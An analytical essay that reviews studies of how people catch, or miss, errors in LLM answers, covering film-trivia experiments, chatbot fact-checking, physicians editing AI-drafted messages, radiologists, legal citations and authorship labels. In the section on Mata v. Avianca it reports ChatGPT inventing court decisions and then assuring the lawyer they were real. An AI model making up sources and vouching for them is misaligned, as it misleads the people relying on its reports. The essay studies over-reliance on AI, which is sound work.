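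People who can't check an answer may still be able to decline to use it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tests whether they do this when an AI offers them an answer. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also ask an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash, which nearly always got these questions wrong.

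| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 44% | 3% | One experiment (the replication of the first) |
| Answered correctly | 27.5% | 9.2% | All conditions without money at stake that measured accuracy |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 | One experiment, without money at stake |

The Next Web reports these results together, which makes them seem to come from the same people. In the experiment that measured confidence, people declined to answer only 17% of the time without AI, compared with 1% with AI. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people how confident they were encouraged them to guess. The effect of AI was in the same direction in all five experiments, including one that displayed the AI's answer automatically, so it doesn't depend on people choosing to ask.

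People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right. Some of them must therefore have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right, so the AI did more than fill gaps in their knowledge.

The scoring exaggerates this a little because it was lenient with vague guesses. On a question about which vehicle a character drives, "a car" counted as correct, while the LLM's more specific answer, a Fiat 500, was wrong. The scoring also accepted green, brown or blue as the colour of a cartoon turtle.

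Three of the experiments also put money at stake for some participants, who gained $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost anything by declining. They should therefore have answered only when they had more than a 50% chance of being right. In the first of these experiments, participants with AI were right 17% of the time and declined 2% of the time, so they lost an average of about 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about 1 cent.

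Participants with AI seem to have misjudged their chances of being right more than they ignored the stakes. Their average confidence was 73.5 out of 100 when money was at stake, and it makes sense to give an answer with a 74% chance of being right. Looking it up may also have seemed pointless, because replacing a wrong answer with a right one was worth 20 cents. A person who saw a 26% chance of error could expect to gain at most about 5 cents from finding the right frame of the film. But answering "I don't know" was free, so the near disappearance of that answer is more informative than any failure to look things up. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants consulted other sources.

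The money had some effect. In the next experiment, which reminded participants of the stakes before every question, those with AI asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. But people without AI declined 41% of the time under the same stakes.

Marcoccia and colleagues had a good reason to use a model that was nearly always wrong. If the AI had been reliable, nobody could have told whether participants who followed it had stopped thinking or had reasonably decided to delegate. Because it was so unreliable, the researchers argue, sensible delegation to a reliable tool can't explain the result. The model, Step 3.5 Flash, was also easy to embed in the survey.

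That argument isn't fully convincing, because participants didn't know that the AI was unreliable. The survey never named the model, and in most experiments participants didn't learn which answers were right. Someone whose usual chatbot answers most factual questions correctly could reasonably have expected the same from this one. So the experiments show that people defer to an unreliable AI, but not that doing so was unreasonable given what they knew.

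The choice of model also means that the fall from 27.5% to 9.2% can't be used to estimate harm in ordinary use. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all three failed on the hardest one but were often right on the others. Access to one of those models might well have raised accuracy. It's also unclear whether "I don't know" answers would fall as much if people had found the AI to be usually right, but a better record seems unlikely to make them more cautious.

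### Who looks at another source

Yazan and colleagues directly observed whether people checked a chatbot's answers. They asked 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 displayed its answer next to each question, and each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

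Most participants either always looked beyond AI tools or never did. Of the six questions, 82 participants visited a website other than an AI tool on every one, 63 on none, and 54 on some. Yet when Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have checked selectively with other AI tools, which these counts exclude, but people seem to think they check more selectively than they do.

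Whether an answer was correct did not predict whether participants checked it. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit other sites, and participants were more likely to visit ordinary websites when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. But checking depended much more on the person than on the question. This is inefficient, because if half of readers check everything and half check nothing, together they check half of all wrong answers, the same share as if they had tossed a coin for each answer.

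Checking ordinary websites also didn't make people more accurate, apparently because the checks failed to reveal the errors. The researchers had picked questions on which sources conflict. For example, the chatbot wrongly answered "Venezuela" to a question about plant biodiversity, and Wikipedia's list of megadiverse countries also ranks Venezuela above Colombia, the correct answer. A participant could check, find support for the wrong answer and keep it. In the checking rule, this means the probability that a check finds the error was low. It would presumably be higher for a drug dose or a court case, which a reader can look up in an authoritative source.

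People who tended to consult other AI tools got more questions right. But they did no better on the questions where they used these tools more than usual, so other traits of these people may explain their higher scores.

The experiment also tested whether a friendly manner discourages checking. Half of the participants had a chatbot that used emojis and emotional language and began its answers with "Amazing question!". The other half had a neutral one that gave the same facts. Warmth made no significant difference to checking, but it roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). It also nearly doubled the odds that they agreed with a right answer (p = 0.057). Yazan and colleagues stress the first effect because the second was not significant, but the two effects are almost the same size and their p-values fall just either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off. It seems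 more likely that warmth makes people slightly readier to agree with any answer, with little effect on their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

These participants probably checked more than most people do. Most of those who started the survey dropped out when they learned they had to install the extension. Those who stayed knew the extension was recording their visits, had a search button in front of them and earned £0.10 for each correct answer.

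Some evidence suggests that AI answers replace searches people would otherwise do. Yazan and colleagues cite the 2024 experiment on medical questions by Kim, Liao and colleagues, in which people with access to AI answers checked facts less and were less accurate than people without access. Less searching isn't always harmful, though. Yazan and colleagues also cite a study by Kaiser and colleagues in which chatbot users visited fewer outside websites than search engine users but were just as good at picking the best option.

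### Why rare errors get less attention

Someone who uses an LLM at work may see hundreds of good answers for every serious error. Two older lines of research suggest that this rarity makes the errors harder to catch, even for people who intend to look for them.

Automation complacency is a decline in how closely people monitor a machine that usually works. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people do two tasks by hand in a simple flight simulation while an automated system watched the engines. Participants were much worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they noticed nearly all the failures. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and attributed complacency to people with several things to do shifting their attention from the automated task to the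 manual ones. They found it among experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not remove it.

People often ask an LLM for one part of a larger task while their attention is on the rest. For example, a manager who asks for market figures while writing a proposal is thinking about the proposal and assumes the figures need no more work.

Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. An operator with limited time should look less often at a system that seldom fails, and will then miss some failures even with a perfect strategy. To prove complacency, researchers would have to show that people check less than is justified by the probability of failure, the loss it would cause, and the time and effort of checking. Few experiments on LLMs come close to this standard, because it requires putting a value on both the loss and the checking.

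The second line of research concerns the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one example from 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for tools. People miss more because, when they seldom find anything, they give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a target. After further experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues concluded that the effect came from this higher threshold and not from lower sensitivity. False alarms fell as misses rose, as they do when a reader becomes more reluctant to object.

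Some of the effect in visual search may come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that it largely disappeared when people could correct their last response, which suggests they had often noticed the target just after pressing the wrong key. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe showed in 2009 that people still miss some kinds of rare target even when they can correct themselves. Reading is slower than searching an image, so the effect may differ in size for text.

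The low-prevalence effect also applies to errors by people, so if a colleague's memos are nearly always right, their rare errors should be hard to catch. In a subject where an LLM makes fewer errors than a colleague, that alone may cause people to miss a larger share of the LLM's errors. The reverse should hold where the colleague is more accurate.

The rarity of errors can't explain the results of the chatbot experiments, however. Shaw and Nave's chatbot and the one Yazan and colleagues used were each wrong about half of the time, and Step 3.5 Flash was wrong on almost every film question. Participants may have trusted the chatbots because of better experiences elsewhere. None of these experiments varied how often the AI was wrong, so they don't directly measure whether people check less as errors become rarer. If the older research applies, people reject an even smaller share of wrong answers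 in everyday use than they did in the laboratory.

### When deference is reasonable

Accepting a source's answers without checking may be the best policy if the source is usually better than the user. Shaw and Nave concede that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and may be optimal when the AI is statistically superior. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of their work from their own business school, says the same about structured tasks.

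In the first experiment, participants with access to a chatbot that was right half of the time answered an average of about 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for those without it. If people had reacted to the chatbot's answers in the same way whatever its error rate, it would have had to be wrong on about 64% of the questions before access to it lowered average accuracy.

With a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the same participants would have got about 69% right. They could have reached 95% by always asking it and accepting its answer. Their main mistake would then have been consulting it too little.

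But average accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Someone who always defers to a source that is right 95% of the time accepts every one of its errors, including any that could injure a patient or lose a lawsuit. Deference is a good policy for most questions, but not when the possible loss is large compared with the effort of checking. People have to notice which questions these are. The rise in confidence is a concern because people who feel sure of an answer have less reason to consider what would happen if it were wrong.

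The policy also depends on the source being better than the user on the question at hand. Participants in the film experiments answered correctly about three times as often without the AI as with it. They could not have known this in advance, and Vafa and colleagues found that people are not good at using an LLM's other answers to predict whether it will be right.

The experiments by Shaw and Nave, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Yazan and colleagues don't show whether people scrutinize an AI less than they would a person, because none included a group with a human adviser. The first two compared people who had a chatbot with people who had no help, and everyone in the third had a chatbot. According to Wharton Executive Education, a human expert's hesitation, qualifications and occasional admissions of ignorance prompt the listener to evaluate the advice, while AI gives few such signals. This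 could plausibly lead people to scrutinize AI less, but Shaw and Nave didn't test it.

Marcoccia and colleagues try to fill the gap with earlier research, noting that people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice. This comparison is weak because people in most of that research had formed their own estimate before they heard the advice, whereas someone who has never seen an Italian comedy has no opinion about what its heroine drives. People can also defer almost completely to a human, as participants who got no feedback did to the confident adviser in an experiment by Sah and colleagues. If Levine's truth-default theory is correct, people seldom question what another person tells them either. A friend who claimed to remember the film might have stopped people from saying "I don't know" as often as the chatbot did.

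## Whether expertise helps

A reviewer who knows the subject may notice some errors without trying, because they contradict what the reviewer already knows. An expert can also check the rest more quickly. A pharmacist can confirm in seconds that a dose is wrong, while a patient has to find a reference work and understand it. But knowledge is not enough to catch most errors, since the peer reviewers at the *BMJ* were experts and found only about 30% of the major ones. For errors by LLMs, most of the evidence comes from studies of doctors.

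### Doctors editing an LLM's messages

More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians answer messages from patients, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply, which a clinician edits before sending. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well clinicians catch errors in such drafts (*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*). They gave 20 practising primary care physicians 18 fictitious patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors.

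One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug, although they were textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which acids build up in the blood.

The epocrates article *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages, and between 13 and 15 of them failed to deal adequately with each error. They did worst on the ketoacidosis error, which only five flagged. On average, each physician missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Only one physician dealt adequately with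 all four.

For each error, 35% to 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent the draft without changing a word. Another four to eight edited the draft but didn't fix the error. They had evidently read it closely enough to want changes, so failing to read the draft can't explain all of the misses. Ignorance can't explain them all either, at least for the ketoacidosis, because primary care physicians learn its signs in training. These physicians may have failed to use what they knew, like people who accept that Moses had an ark.

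Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That is plausible, although 4 errors in 18 drafts is a high rate, presumably higher than in a real inbox. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

The study is small, and the misspelled medicine may not be a serious error if every pharmacist would recognise it. The summaries also give no false alarm rate for the 14 sound drafts. The biggest limitation for comparing AI and human errors is that no group reviewed the same errors in drafts attributed to a colleague. A doctor skimming a nurse's draft at the end of the day might also miss the ketoacidosis. The study therefore gives a worrying detection rate for AI drafts, but no evidence that the same physicians would have caught more of the mistakes if a person had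 made them.

### Experts and beginners given the same wrong advice

To find out what expertise adds, researchers need to give the same wrong advice to people with different levels of expertise. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues did this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) with 27 radiologists, though their study did not involve LLMs. The radiologists graded mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI.

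| Radiologists | Accuracy when the suggestion was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the beginners, but still gave the wrong grade more than half the time. A hospital could easily overlook this gap between the two groups. If a system were right 95% of the time, the beginners would grade about 77% of all cases correctly and the most experienced about 80%, despite a gap of 26 percentage points on the cases where the system was wrong.

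Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. Some radiologists would have misread these images anyway, so the table can't show how many mistakes the suggestions caused. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, cites a study with such a baseline and reports that wrong AI recommendations made its 223 healthcare professionals significantly less accurate than they were with no recommendations. The review also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often.

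Experts miss errors partly because they look less carefully. In another mammography study, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was nothing to see. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the radiologists' eyes also settled on these cases less often and for less time.

The closest comparison between experts and the public for text written by an LLM concerns skin disease. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two experiments, one with 623 lay people and one with 153 primary care physicians. An AI system suggested a diagnosis, and some participants also saw an LLM's explanation of it.

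Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that the LLM's explanations affected lay people's accuracy more than any other kind of explanation tested, raising it by about 13% when the AI was right and lowering it by about 21% when it was wrong. If those are percentage points, the AI would have to be right at least 62% of the time (21/34) for the explanations to help lay people more than they hurt. The physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

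Xu thinks experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while a beginner may treat it as part of the evidence. This fits what Steyvers and colleagues found about long explanations. It also means, as Xu told MIT IMES for *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the people with the most to gain from medical AI are often the most easily misled by it.

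Physicians did become more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment, especially when it came with an LLM's explanation. This may partly explain why the physicians in Biro's study did so much worse. They started with a drafted reply, which they could edit without making a diagnosis. They could approve it just by considering whether it read well, whereas someone asked what is wrong with a child has to consider the symptoms. However, the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

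### Wrong diagnoses from ChatGPT

Even doctors trained in the weaknesses of LLMs do worse when an LLM gives them wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. They meant the errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but identifiable by a trained doctor.

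In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given a flawed set. Three other physicians, who didn't know which advice each participant had received, scored the two groups' diagnostic reasoning at an average of 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

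These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because three of the second group's six cases had sound recommendations. If the second group matched the other group's 90.5% on those three, it must have got about 62% right on the three with errors to average about 76%. So physicians probably still reached the right diagnosis more often than not when the advice was wrong, but much less often than when it was good.

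It's harder to tell whether the wrong advice did any harm, because no group diagnosed the cases without an LLM. If physicians working alone would have got 62% right, those given flawed recommendations only missed out on the help that the other group received. If physicians working alone would have got 80% right, the errors misled them badly. The 20 hours of training didn't make physicians immune to the errors, but the trial can't show whether it made them better at catching errors, because there was no untrained group.

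A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had a similar design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light, averaged from the ratings of three LLMs from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the cases with errors, they scored about 15 points higher on those cases.

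A red light only marks the advice as doubtful, without giving the right diagnosis, so some of the physicians in the other group probably had the knowledge to do better, or could have looked it up, but didn't realise they needed it. The same was true of Shaw and Nave's participants, who solved many of their reasoning problems only when they had rewards and feedback.

Experts can also resist an LLM when they shouldn't. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomized trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have rejected good suggestions or asked the model the wrong questions, but either way they gained little from using it. Experts who ignored everything an LLM wrote would reject all of its errors and do no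 better than these physicians. Sánchez concludes that the evidence on harm from wrong advice comes from single or limited studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

### Whether an expert can use the LLM's reasoning

If experts check explanations against what they know, a more detailed explanation should give them more to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) examined this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or two scans. One group had no help, and the others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats, including any mistakes it had made on its own.

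| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's diagnosis was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Followed it when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% | 81–90% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% | 75–88% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 91–94% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, 12.2 percentage points above those who had no help and 7.2 points above those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors.

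The table only partly supports that conclusion. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with the reasoning and slightly less often without it. The reasoning seems to have made them readier to accept right diagnoses. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which by itself would make its readers more accurate. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it wasn't statistically significant when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format.

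The clearest result is that the lists did badly. Doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to keep an open mind, but they mostly followed the first item even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages people from thinking of a sixth. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only seven cases in the list format, five with a bare diagnosis and four with step-by-step reasoning, and these weren't all the same cases. A single very misleading scan could therefore shift the percentages a lot.

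The results were similar for radiologists with more and less than 12 years of experience, and specialists benefited from the reasoning on cases in their own field. GPT-4 alone still did better than any of the groups.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when an LLM's response was biased, physicians often failed to improve on their first answer or did worse. The odds ratio was about 46, but the confidence interval ran from 6 to nearly 6,000, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. There was no sign that showing physicians the model's reasoning reduced the effect. They tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or poor, so it seems that some of them could tell the response was bad but didn't know the right answer, which is unsurprising for very rare diseases.

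### How much clinicians say they check

In all of these experiments, the participants had time set aside for the task and knew somebody would look at their answers. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, asked staff at a Romanian hospital about their ordinary work. Of the 126 respondents, 56 used an LLM at least once a week for clinical documents, mostly referral letters and discharge summaries. On average, these users said they checked 70.3% of the outputs line by line before putting them into a patient's record.

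Even if a line-by-line check caught every error, errors would remain in the other 30% of documents unless users are good at choosing which ones to check. They may be. Stoiacovici and colleagues point out that experienced users might concentrate on the passages they consider risky and skim the rest. But Yazan and colleagues' participants described their checking as more selective than it was, so self-reports like these deserve some caution.

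Of the 56 users, 36 (64%) had noticed at least one error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety. The share who received such an error is at least as high, because users can report only the errors they noticed. Those 36 said they checked 74% of outputs, compared with 64% for the others. Finding an error may have made them more careful, or careful people may find more errors. Users who trusted the tools more tended to check less, but the correlation was modest (−0.31) and the direction of cause is again unclear.

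Checking a document line by line also works better for some errors than for others. Stoiacovici and colleagues cite a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which LLM versions had more errors than physicians' versions, mainly because they left things out, but reviewers rated the two equal in overall quality. In the consent forms that Xie and colleagues studied, the LLM's main problem was fabrication, so clinicians need to look for both kinds of error.

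### Invented court decisions

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer with three decades of experience relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. The opposing lawyers couldn't find them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

Legal expertise is of limited use for spotting invented court decisions. No lawyer knows every decision, so an invented one with a plausible name and reference looks much like a real one that the reader hasn't come across. The reliable way to catch it is to look it up, which takes a few minutes, and a careful clerk can do this as well as a senior partner. A real decision that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, because somebody has to read it and understand the law.

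Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, maintains a public database of court decisions about filings that contain material invented by AI. Nobody can calculate from it how often lawyers and judges catch LLM errors, because a case enters the database only after somebody has noticed the invention and a court has dealt with it in a decision. For example, a count of 1,000 cases would mean a detection rate of 80% if courts had received 1,250 filings with invented citations, but 10% if they had received 10,000.

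The count also can't measure how often lawyers catch fabrications in their own drafts, because those never reach a court. In every case counted, the person who filed the document missed the fabrication and someone else caught it. Many of these people were representing themselves, so the misses aren't all failures by experts. The count may rise because people are using LLMs more or because opponents and judges have started to look up every citation, and a rise that came entirely from better checking could be good news.

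### Programs that pass the reviewer's tests

Programmers, unlike doctors and lawyers, can check an answer by running it as code. In a study by Wen and colleagues, students who tested programs caught more than half of the wrong ones, even after the model had been trained with RLHF. That compares well with Panko's estimates for a programmer inspecting code alone, so errors in LLM code might seem easier to catch than errors in human code.

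But code inspectors have to find each error, whereas Wen's evaluators only had to decide whether a program worked as a whole. The evaluators could have caught about half of the wrong programs by tossing a coin.

Running a program reveals an error only if the tester tries an input that triggers it. For example, a program meant to find the largest number in a list might start by assuming that the largest so far is zero. It gives the right answer for 3, 8 and 5, and fails only if every number is negative. A programmer who has made that mistake before will try a list of negative numbers. Experience presumably helps most in choosing such inputs, but ten students are too few, and too similar, to show how much.

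### Work beyond the reviewer's own ability

A doctor who doubts an LLM's diagnosis can examine the patient and make their own. Reviewers can't check work this way if they couldn't have produced it themselves, however much time they had.

A reviewer who couldn't have produced an answer may still be able to check it. Someone who can't solve a hard Sudoku can confirm in a minute that a completed grid is right, because the rules are simple and the whole grid is visible. Mathematical proofs are similar in principle, since each step should follow from earlier ones, and a reader can follow a proof they would never have found. In practice, proofs for specialists skip steps that the author considers obvious, and those steps can contain errors. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found the flaw.

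In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which the author has to spell out every step. A small program at the core of Lean checks that each step follows from the rules. OpenAI warned that the results without such a proof could contain errors.

For a result with a Lean proof, a reader doesn't need to look for a bad step, provided that Lean itself works correctly. The reader does need to check that the theorem in Lean matches the one stated in the manuscript. For counting numbers, for example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, because there are no negative counting numbers. It also defines division by zero as giving zero. An author who forgets this can correctly prove something other than the intended theorem. Checking the statement takes expertise, but it means reading only the theorem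 and its definitions, which are often far shorter than the proof. Lean can also list the assumptions behind a proof, which makes it hard to hide an extra one.

If a result has no Lean proof, the reader has to follow the whole argument, and perhaps only a handful of people can. At a week per manuscript, one specialist would need almost 14 years to read all 722, assuming any one person knew enough mathematics to do so. Specialists usually save time by relying on what they know about an author, such as whether she has been careful before and which techniques she has mastered. They have little experience of this kind with a new model, and Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that its success on one problem may be a poor guide to its success on the next. Readers can also be suspicious of a result that seems too good to be true, but that suspicion is less informative when a model really can prove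 surprising things.

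## The same claim from a person and from an AI

A mathematician might skim a proof because its author is usually careful. Readers also check emails and medical leaflets less closely when they trust the source, so their beliefs about people and LLMs may affect how many errors they catch. But people and LLMs also write differently, which may make errors easier or harder to see.

These two effects can partly offset each other. Suppose readers catch 50% of the errors in a colleague's memos and 40% of the errors in an LLM's. Suppose also that they catch 56% of the colleague's errors when the memos are labeled as AI-written, because the label makes them warier. Believing that an AI wrote the memos then raises detection by 6 points, and the LLM's way of writing lowers it by 16. The overall gap of 10 points understates how much the LLM's writing lowers detection.

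### What an authorship label does to a bad argument

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) changed only the source label on comments to measure how readers' beliefs about the source affected their judgments. They asked 505 people in the United States to each rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, a mistake in reasoning that can make a weak argument look convincing. One comment argued that because fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, people there should stick to the tradition. Readers can find a fallacy without knowing the subject, so the experiment mostly tests whether they think about the argument.

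Participants first read a short introduction to fallacies. Four of the five groups also read a sentence saying that the comments were written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. The fifth group read nothing about the source. In fact, people had written all the comments with some help from an AI. Every group rated comments from the same pool on a scale from 1 ("not at all logically accurate") to 5 ("completely logically accurate").

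| Label | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

The experiment gives fairly good evidence that telling people an AI wrote something doesn't make them noticeably more critical than they would have been anyway. Readers were much harder on bad arguments with an AI label than on the same arguments with a human one, but distrust of AI doesn't seem to explain the gap. Compared with no label, the AI label made no significant difference (p = 0.52), and the small difference was towards leniency. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the AI label, calculated from the test statistic, runs from 0.03 points stricter to 0.30 points more lenient.

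The human label is what changed people's judgments. It raised the average score of fallacious comments by almost a full point and left sound comments where they were. A reader who had simply become more generous would have raised both scores. These readers had become worse at separating good arguments from bad ones, and the gap between the two shrank to less than a third of its size without a label. In the terms of signal detection theory, that looks like a loss of sensitivity and not just a higher threshold for objecting. (Ratings on a five-point scale don't give a detection rate, so nobody can calculate d′ from these averages.)

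Nahar and colleagues think that readers who saw a human label relied on it and thought less about the argument. Participants who saw either of the two labels that put the human first finished in about 25 minutes instead of 28, roughly six seconds less per comment. They were no less confident in their ratings than the other labelled groups.

The experiment can't rule out another explanation, that readers noticed the fallacy and forgave it. People expect ordinary commenters to argue loosely, and it can feel petty to give a stranger two out of five for a remark about snakes. Forgiveness would raise the scores of bad arguments only, because good ones have no fallacy to forgive. It would also make people faster. Asking readers to underline the mistake, or paying them to find it, could distinguish the two explanations.

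The effect of the human label is also a little odd. People usually write the comments under news articles, so readers without a label might be expected to assume a human author and be equally lenient. Perhaps they no longer assume this, or perhaps readers don't think about the author unless a label mentions one. The results held among the 415 participants who correctly remembered their label, so inattention to the label doesn't explain them. But this was one experiment with short comments, a single label for the whole session and a fallacy in every second comment, so the size of the effect could be quite different in other settings.

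Other work agrees at least about the AI label. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gallegos and colleagues, which reported that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. They also cite Zhang and Gosline's 2023 paper on persuasive writing, whose title, *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, would fit the table above.

The labels for mixed authorship matter most for office work, where a growing share of documents are written by both a person and an LLM. Readers treated "human with AI assistance" almost exactly like "human", and "AI with human assistance" almost exactly like "AI". When Nahar and colleagues asked participants how they thought the comments had been written, participants took the first label to mean that an AI had polished a human's ideas, and the second to mean that a human had refined an AI's ideas. So if an employee tidies up an LLM's analysis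 and sends it under her own name, her colleagues may treat the LLM's mistakes with the leniency they reserve for people.

Nahar and colleagues also gave the comments to three LLMs (GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5), and the labels made little difference to the models' ratings. Without labels, people seem to have distinguished fallacious comments from sound ones at least as well as the models did. People rated fallacious comments 1.47 points below sound ones, compared with 1.34 for Gemini, 0.80 for GPT-5.2 and 0.74 for Claude. The comparison is rough because models may use the scale differently from people.

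### When people prefer a machine's advice

Nahar's participants judged arguments. Older research asked whose advice people would follow, and some of it found a preference for the machine.

In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people, which they called algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received a number as advice and could revise their guess. Everyone got the same number, but some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. On average, participants moved 45% of the way towards the number when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from people. The researchers found the same preference in forecasts of which songs would be popular and who would be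 attracted to whom. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professional forecasters gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Many other studies have found the opposite. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, to find out when each preference occurs. Its explanation is that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and see no need for the answer to be tailored to a particular person, and otherwise prefer humans. People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations on tasks that met both conditions and favoured humans by 0.50 on all other tasks.

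These averages predict individual studies poorly. For tasks that favour AI, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives a range of −0.14 to 0.67, which should contain 80% of true effects in new studies after eight outliers are removed. Some of these tasks would therefore still show a slight preference for humans. The studies are also old for a question about large language models. Those listed in the supplement end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and cover hotel robots, self-driving cars, hiring software and automated news. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* also found that appreciation was weaker in what people did than in what they said, which matters here because detecting an error is a behaviour.

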